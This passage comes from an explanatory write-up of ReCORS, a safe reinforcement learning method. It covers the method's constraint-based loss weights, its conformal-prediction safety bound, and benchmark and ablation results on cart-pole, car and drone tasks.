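Constraint $i$ has the form $\bar h_i(s)+b_i\le0$, so a variable gets more weight if it strongly affects a constraint with a small limit. On their cart-pole task, the pole must stay within 0.2 radians of upright and the cart within 2.4 metres of the centre. Written as four one-sided limits, these constraints give the angle a weight of 36, the position about 2 and each velocity 1.

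The researchers accept that this may raise the total prediction error and lower the reward. They call the weights a heuristic, and the formula has two weaknesses. It depends on the units, since measuring the angle in degrees would change its weight from 36 to about 1.2 while multiplying its squared error by about 3,300. It also gives velocity no extra weight unless velocity appears in a constraint, even though it affects whether a car can stop before a wall.

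ReCORS then uses the model to estimate how likely a policy is to stay safe for $K$ steps. It measures the model's errors on 1,000 new trajectories and draws intervals around each forecast wide enough to cover 90% of them, a method called conformal prediction. A starting state passes if every state within its intervals is safe. If $V$ of $N$ new starting states pass, the probability of staying safe is at least

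$$\left(\frac VN-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}\right)(1-\alpha)(1-\delta).$$

The experiments use $N=2{,}000$, $\alpha=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$. Even if every starting state passes, the guarantee is only about 83%, so up to about one in six episodes could still have a violation.

Ma and colleagues compared ReCORS with five safe learning algorithms in seven settings, including lane following and drone flight. On cart-pole, ReCORS had a useful guarantee for at least 50 steps, while none of the other algorithms had one beyond 20 steps, or one second. Over much longer periods, ReCORS violated constraints in a very small share of time steps. That share was far lower than the others' with a drone in three dimensions, and about as low as the best of theirs in the other settings.

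Some of the other algorithms matched ReCORS on safety only because their drones hardly moved. Others earned more reward than ReCORS in several settings but were much less safe. In one drone task, ReCORS did best on both reward and safety.

The algorithms in these comparisons differ in many ways besides the weights, but an ablation isolates the weights' effect on the three-dimensional drone and on a simulated car that has to reach a goal. Replacing the safety weights with equal weights lowered the verified safety, and the version with safety weights still earned a good reward. Both versions used one-step training, so the gain came from changing which errors the loss penalized most. But the gain is in the guarantee, which can improve simply because the intervals around the important variables are narrower, so the ablation doesn't establish that the weights prevented any violations.
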